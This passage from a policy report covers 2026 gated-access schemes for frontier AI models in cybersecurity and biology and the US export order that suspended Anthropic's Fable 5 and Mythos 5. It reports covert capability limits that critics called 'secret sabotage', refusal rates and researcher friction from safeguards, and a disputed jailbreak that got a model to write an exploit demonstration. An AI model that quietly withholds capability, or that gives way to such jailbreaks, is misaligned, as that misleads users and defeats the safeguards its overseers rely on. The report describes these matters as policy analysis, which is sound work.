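The company soon applied this argument to governments. In mid-April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, it was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies for their own use. By the end of the month, it was opening the programme to vetted federal, state and local bodies. In Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the tools should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50". OpenAI also promised to include smaller operators of critical infrastructure,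 such as school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. OpenAI also had a commercial opportunity, since Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely without danger. It argued that a more gradual approach was needed to slow an arms race with hackers. Its choice of partners strengthens this argument. When Microsoft fixes its software, a small hospital that uses it benefits without access to the model. A few dozen well-chosen organisations can therefore provide much of the defensive benefit, while every additional user is another account that someone might steal or abuse. Excluding a defender by mistake is also easier to correct than admitting an abuser. Anthropic can admit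 the defender a month later, but closing the abuser's account doesn't undo an attack.

This is a good argument for the first months after a large jump in capability, provided that attackers have nothing comparable and the partners can patch what they find. It weakens as other models catch up, and it is also weaker for software that an organisation wrote for itself, because no outside vendor will repair it.

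The companies also judged their models differently. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 as "High" in cyber capability and thought its existing safeguards were sufficient for broad deployment. When it rated GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, it began, like Anthropic, with a small group of selected customers. Anthropic, by contrast, widened access in October by opening its programme to applicants. By then the companies disagreed more about which models needed a narrow release, and for how long, than about whether to start with one.

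OpenAI has published very few figures on misuse, which would help show whether it can admit thousands of users safely. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI said in November that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI's help pages and its announcements up to August don't give the number of applications, refusals or removals, or say how often vetted members have abused their access. In November it said it was seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm, but that statement wasn't specific to vetted members.

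### Competition among security companies

The "kingmakers" complaint applies to both programmes. Axios argues that competitive advantage among security firms used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. It reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets both AI companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone, while both are considering stock-market listings.

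OpenAI had addressed this concern in April. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Baker said that OpenAI didn't want to be the only one deciding who gets its tools, and that it would take some guidance from the White House. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch. Anthropic was already working on a formal application scheme.

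OpenAI's answer is more convincing for Blue than for Red. An identity check is an objective criterion, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Assessing that ability requires judgement, and established firms will find it easier to demonstrate. OpenAI's risk framework doesn't resolve this because, as The Next Web points out, it governs capability, not who gets access.

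The rules for serving customers matter even more to competitors. Ordinary members may use Daybreak only for internal work. To build the models into a product or a managed service, a company must join the partner programme that OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes. Partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which also took part in Glasswing, and large consultancies such as Accenture and PwC. Customers benefit from the partner's work but don't get access to the model themselves. A start-up can apply to join. Until OpenAI accepts it, it can use Blue to secure its own code but can't sell the same service to anyone else.

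The rules are less clear for small testing firms. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but it excludes "customer-facing workflows". A firm whose business is testing clients' systems may therefore have to become a partner. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, but this doesn't help small vendors compete.

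Some independent researchers say that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all of them. A researcher who works alone can't apply for Red, and may find an open-weight model more useful for this work than a stronger model that refuses.

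## Biology: gated general models and managed access to specialised tools

OpenAI relaxes its biology safeguards only for organisations and university labs, and it examines how they control their staff as well as who they are. In cybersecurity, by contrast, an individual who shows OpenAI a government ID can get fewer refusals from some models. For AI tools that do nothing but biology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has proposed rating each tool by its potential for misuse and setting the checks on users accordingly.

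### OpenAI's two schemes for life scientists

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the more general scheme. An institution that already has a service agreement with OpenAI can ask its account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. If OpenAI approves the application, the institution gets more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

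The second scheme controls access to GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI launched on 16 April 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. The first users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*). In May OpenAI admitted selected government bodies and developers working on biodefence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using the model to help design medical countermeasures, and the vaccine coalition CEPI is using it in work on an Ebola strain that has no licensed vaccine (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Organisations outside the United States could join the preview from June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*), and the preview ended in September.

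An applicant must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form from the preview period, also required a procedure for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The organisation had to limit the model to staff with an approved need and withdraw access promptly when the need ended. The person submitting the form had to show a government ID. OpenAI's public criteria are much more specific about governance and computer security than about laboratory biosafety.

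Most of this evidence concerns the applicant's control over its own staff. OpenAI can confirm that a drug company exists and develops drugs, but it can't easily judge whether one of the company's several hundred scientists has a good reason for asking a particular question, so it leaves much of that judgement to the company. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment or a publication.

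OpenAI now divides approved organisations into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery members use the older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 under separate safeguards and stricter monitoring, and need a further review to move to Rosalind Research. Both tiers cover internal work only, so a software company can't build the model into a product for other laboratories.

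### What approval unlocks

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on biology and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names vetting as the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses automated monitors to block unsafe answers from its flagship models as they are generated, but it did not do this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at its release in June. Instead, it used classifiers and account information to flag suspicious activity for review, and could then restrict or revoke access. Anthropic relies on much the same combination for its Red Team users in cybersecurity.

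OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but had not specifically trained it on virology or the creation of biological threats. In those areas, OpenAI expected it to score lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer. Approved customers get a model that is better at ordinary research and will discuss things the general model refuses to.

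Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or fine-tuning. The two differ only in which requests they refuse and who may use them. On a set of questions about biological risks, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent.

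In biology, OpenAI has therefore moved towards the method Anthropic uses for Fable and Mythos, in which different customers get the same model with different limits. The change made the restricted model somewhat more cautious. The older model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, had refused only 1.8 per cent of the same questions, possibly because OpenAI had trained it specifically to answer them.

### NTI's framework for specialised tools

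Biological AI tools learn from biological data, such as protein structures or genome sequences, and produce predictions or designs. One might predict whether a drug molecule will attach to a protein. Most can't draft a letter or explain a virology paper. Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts before drawing up NTI's system, which they describe in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The system first assigns a tool to one of four risk levels, then distinguishes between users who want to download it and those who want to use it through a hosted interface.

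| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many forms of life, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
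| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to confirm its predictions | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The rating depends mainly on whether someone could use the tool to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Three features can raise it: training on new experimental data that nobody else has, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and accuracy across many organisms. A proper assessment would also need experts who know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck. Few academic developers have access to them, so Carter and Butchello offer the examples and risk factors as a substitute. Two developers could easily rate similar tools differently.

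The checks become stricter with each category of user. To confirm that someone is identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer might arrange a video call or inspect a government ID, and look for publications or other signs of a scientific career. To verify a specific project, it would examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order already vet customers in similar ways, and ask for more when an order resembles part of a pathogen.

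Hosting lowers the requirements by one step for every tool above the first level, because the host keeps the weights and can monitor use. Even a count of queries may reveal that an account is being used in ways unusual for a researcher, and the host can then question the user or stop answering their queries.

The same arrangement can reach people who could not use a free download. Running a downloaded model requires suitable computers and the expertise to set it up, while a hosted tool can need little more than a browser. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, through a hosted interface, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. A biologist in a poorly funded department may well get more from the hosted version than from the weights.

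Hosting has drawbacks for science, though. Researchers sometimes need the code, data and weights to reproduce a result or adapt a model to a new organism, and Carter and Butchello want developers to accept these as legitimate reasons for access. Hosting also means paying for computers and checking users for years, which is difficult for a university group whose members leave every few years. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

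Controlling access to a tool achieves little if a competent outsider can rebuild it. Anyone competent who has the code and training data can do so, unless the computation is too expensive. For this reason Yassif, in a commentary on NTI's work, argues for managed access to the large pathogen datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. She thinks withdrawing data that is already public would be futile and could harm public health. Nobody has settled how much new data such controls would have to cover.

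### Why the same rating doesn't work for a general model

A specialised tool can be rated almost like an item on a control list because it does one kind of work. If a model only designs variants of a dangerous virus, a developer that knows the model's risk level already knows most of what it needs to know about any request, and can set access conditions once for the whole tool.

A general model contains school-level biology, the biology used in weapons laboratories, and much that is unrelated to biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 have the same rating. As in cybersecurity, the rating doesn't determine who may use a model. OpenAI sells some "High" models to the general public and restricts others to vetted laboratories. If NTI's fourth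 level applied to GPT-6 Astra as a whole, people would have to justify their need for the model even if they only wanted a cooking recipe.

OpenAI therefore has to restrict access by function and user. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training, but how well this works depends on the method. If a model retains that knowledge, the provider must judge requests whose purpose is often as unclear as in cybersecurity. Chemical weapons law addresses a similar problem by regulating toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, and OpenAI likewise compares a customer's activity with the use it approved.

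The two kinds of system are also beginning to merge. General models can operate specialised tools for users, and Yassif points out that this makes the tools easier for non-experts to use. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosted access with basic checks on users would help keep AI agents out of sensitive tools. OpenAI offers all users of its programming app a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

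### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to produce weapons of a known kind. The second concerns expert teams with moderate resources producing novel weapons that could do far more damage. OpenAI distinguishes its "High" and "Critical" levels in much the same way.

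The thresholds need different safeguards because they concern different people. A novice needs a lot of help over a long period, so a classifier that blocks most of that help may be enough to make the project fail. Anthropic's biology classifiers for Fable suit this case. An expert team needs help with only a few hard steps and can phrase its questions as any other laboratory would. It might also be part of a laboratory that would pass vetting. Above the second threshold, a provider would therefore need stronger protection against theft of the weights and against misuse by approved customers.

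Providers mostly use computer-based tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's tests include a set of risk questions, of which GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. Because the model might be able to answer questions it refuses, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The model scored 85 per cent on this measure, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability. It passed the corresponding mark on three of four such tests. But a model can answer questions about laboratory work correctly without being able to guide a beginner through it.

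### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI, while the 77 in the other could also use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day. Together the tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the product was a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

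The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine did, four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Participants with AI also tended to get further in tasks they didn't finish.

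The main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The trial was designed on the expectation that about 19 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. At the rates observed, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

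The models have also changed since then. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended. They struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind the following April, the largest improvement it reported over GPT-5.4 on one benchmark was in designing DNA and enzymes for this kind of work. GPT-Rosalind-6 then succeeded in 37.7 per cent of first attempts on a genomics test, compared with 16.7 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

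However, the trial also gives reason for caution about these scores. The 2025 models had done very well on biology benchmarks, yet participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the best models. They also switched off the safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not what the public could have got from them. Because all the participants were novices, the trial has almost no bearing on the second threshold, which concerns experts and novel weapons.

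### Researchers who run into the safeguards

Broad safeguards hinder scientists whose ordinary questions sound dangerous. Many chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily, though vaccine researchers have good reason to ask. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called these refusals "frustrating" but thought they were right, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, a reprint of a TIME article.

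OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but defends them as a conservative choice. Its remedy is to vet users and give those it verifies trusted access. According to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?*, a spokesperson told TIME that this lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk. The arrangement helps Diggans's employer more than it helps a researcher whose institution can't pass the vetting.

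Carter and Butchello's interviewees also worried that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess each applicant's circumstances. OpenAI has a separate plan for academic laboratories, but only at universities in the United States.

Suppose a small virology group at a Kenyan university wants to use a medium-risk design tool. Under NTI's framework, an institutional email address and a quick check of the group's affiliation could be enough for hosted access. To use GPT-Rosalind, the group would need its university to apply under a business agreement and show that it has controls against insider misuse, a named safety officer and secure accounts. If the university can't do that, the group can still use OpenAI's general models with the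 free plugin, but those models will refuse some requests.

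## The United States export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it remains unclear whether export law covers a model that never leaves American servers, and how much say the government now has over who gets the strongest models first.

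### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. When Anthropic released them on 9 June, it put classifiers in front of Fable for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they caught. The cybersecurity block covered exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one computer to the next. The biology block was broader and caught most requests in biology and chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. In more than 95 per cent of early sessions, no request fell back to Opus, and Fable performed practically as well as Mythos.

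Anthropic can lift the safeguards separately. Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity blocks, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew covert limits on some of Fable's capabilities soon after the launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". These limits were separate from the classifiers, whose interventions users can see.

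This design lets the public use a very strong model for ordinary work, but it makes the classifiers more important, because a jailbreak could expose capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell without them. A jailbreak of a weaker model would expose only what that model can do. Before the launch, outside testers who were offered rewards for a universal jailbreak spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and found none. Another tester found that Fable did not comply with any harmful single-message request, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, and Anthropic thinks that complete resistance is probably impossible.

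### From release to restoration

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick required an individual licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restrictions also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why they were necessary. The company's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday.

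On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the terms Reddie quotes. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later the department removed the requirement for both models.

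| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, with safeguards | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter classifier | Approved organisations, with Anthropic consulting the government about the remaining Glasswing partners |

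The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, since officials could vet a list of 100 organisations but not the public.

Lutnick attached conditions to the release. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

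### Why an order about foreigners stopped service for everyone

US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. An American company may therefore need a licence to show controlled designs to a foreign engineer in its California office. Lutnick's letter expressly included deemed exports.

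To comply, Anthropic had to know each user's nationality, so blocking internet connections from abroad was not enough. Internet addresses and payment cards don't show nationality, and a business account shows where the company is registered but not its employees' nationalities. When a customer builds a product on the API, Anthropic may see only the customer's key and know nothing about the product's users. Anthropic does inspect identity documents for its verification programme, but it had no means of doing so on a Friday evening for a product that, by the company's own account, hundreds of millions of people could use. The order took effect immediately, leaving no time to build a check.

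Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose by showing every customer how much disruption the order caused. This is possible, since Anthropic might have been able to restore service to a few customers whose staff it could verify. But each mistake could have brought penalties, and the government itself took two weeks to approve a list of organisations.

The second letter approved whole organisations, so the nationality of a listed company's employees no longer mattered. It still matters for companies outside such a list, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish who their users are.

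### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic first described the evidence on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model "to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a small number of minor flaws, all already known.

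Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

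Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit demonstration in its first statement. Exploit development is one of the functions it intends to block on Fable, so the safeguards failed at least once if they are judged by whether they block those functions. Anthropic instead judges the incident by whether Fable gave an attacker anything he could not get elsewhere. By that standard the safeguards did not fail, because he could have used Haiku. Anthropic describes the incident as a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work.

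The government has said little about its own view. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg that week, and the administration later cited the fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher's warning reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and set off a frenzied process within the administration. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown say the warning was that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted cybersecurity capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits, which is much more serious than the warning Anthropic describes. The Next Web adds that officials may have worried about a China-linked group using the technique to reach Mythos, but treats this as unconfirmed because the sources are anonymous.

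Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a warning. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's product. Officials could not know on the first day whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, and a pause is easier to reverse than an attack. These reasons support a short suspension while somebody tests the claim, but they are less persuasive for a shutdown of more than two weeks if, as Anthropic says, models already on the market could do the same work.

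Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, security specialists and academics wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to express concern. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed there was a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this technique, although it ran the decisive comparison with other models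 itself.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. These interruptions affect every Fable customer, including Americans whom the order never targeted, and occur in the kind of work that the hospital with the faulty booking program wanted done.

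The company also proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, so that developers and governments would have an agreed basis for deciding when to act. The four criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. But if it needed little more than a request to fix some code, it might score high on the third. Its overall score would then depend on how the scheme weighs the criteria, which Anthropic had not decided when it published the proposal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme.

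### The legal theory and the objections to it

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown, he cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

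To use these powers, the department has to treat the model as something the regulations cover. Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was required. The definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when the people drafting export rules did not have systems like Claude in mind.

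Even if the model is a controlled item, customers never receive it. The department's earlier advisory opinions held that remote use of software is not an export. Companies across the industry had relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when Mayer Brown wrote. The department's reason, given in guidance on cloud computing, was that a provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

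Reddie sets out the reasoning that could support the order. If access to a model counts as a deemed export, letting someone use a capability is comparable to giving them controlled technical knowledge. The comparison has some force, because an engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague needs a licence even though no object changes hands, and the colleague might learn just as much from a model's answer. But it works only for answers that contain something sensitive, such as a new exploit. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with controlled technology, and the order covered all of it. Mayer Brown considers the narrower reading that the department wanted to control the models' offensive output without claiming authority over AI models in general. That may well have been the department's motive, but it doesn't match the breadth of the licence requirement.

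Another objection is that the military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, while the order applied to every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian writing legal software. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

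Mayer Brown also suggests that the department could instead publish technical limits and place models above them in a holding category called 0Y521. Every developer would then know in advance which models the government is concerned about, whereas an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it.

### The law in December

Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

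The department's support for the bill weakens its case for the June order, because the department apparently thought it needed a new law. If the bill passes, it will remove the objection that remote use is not an export, but the department will still have to show that a model is an item within its jurisdiction.

In November the department went further, without waiting for Congress, with a rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority for every part of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement,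 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

The rule only partly supports the theory behind the June order. It shows that the department is now willing to regulate remote use, but it covers chips and servers, which an exporter physically ships, not hosted models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also formally removed the unenforced 2025 control on model weights. The department will take comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

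A court could have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its Canadian developers, who work from Canada, had lost access to Fable while building it into the company's products. Legion argues that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claims the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the court to annul the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

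The court does not appear to have ruled on Legion's lawsuit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide there is nothing left to annul. In that case, the department could send a similar letter to another developer without any court having examined the first one.

### The government's list of trusted partners

On 2 June, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give federal agencies access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the National Security Agency and other agencies would build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The agencies would also help choose the "trusted partners"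 that get a model before the public does.

The scheme is voluntary, and under section three, nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company had sued to overturn the label.

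OpenAI went through a similar process before the details were ready. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two companion models, Terra and Luna, but at the government's request it initially limited them to a small group of partners. Combs quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The AsiaOne report says the administration had approved about 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether it only informed officials of the list or also let them remove names from it.

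OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company accepted a phased release because it could not rule out unforeseen risks, especially when people combine the model with other tools. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" and expected to release the models more widely within weeks. OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but two weeks earlier the same government had issued an order that shut down the best products of Anthropic, its main competitor.

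Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were choosing who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, put some of the responsibility on Amodei, who he said had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as close to a cyber weapon. Both may be right. Anthropic's warnings gave officials good reason to take an interest in the model, but they don't explain why officials had to choose recipients without published rules.

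By July the government's role seemed to be growing. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) took this to mean that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed official approval. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and told CNBC that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models.

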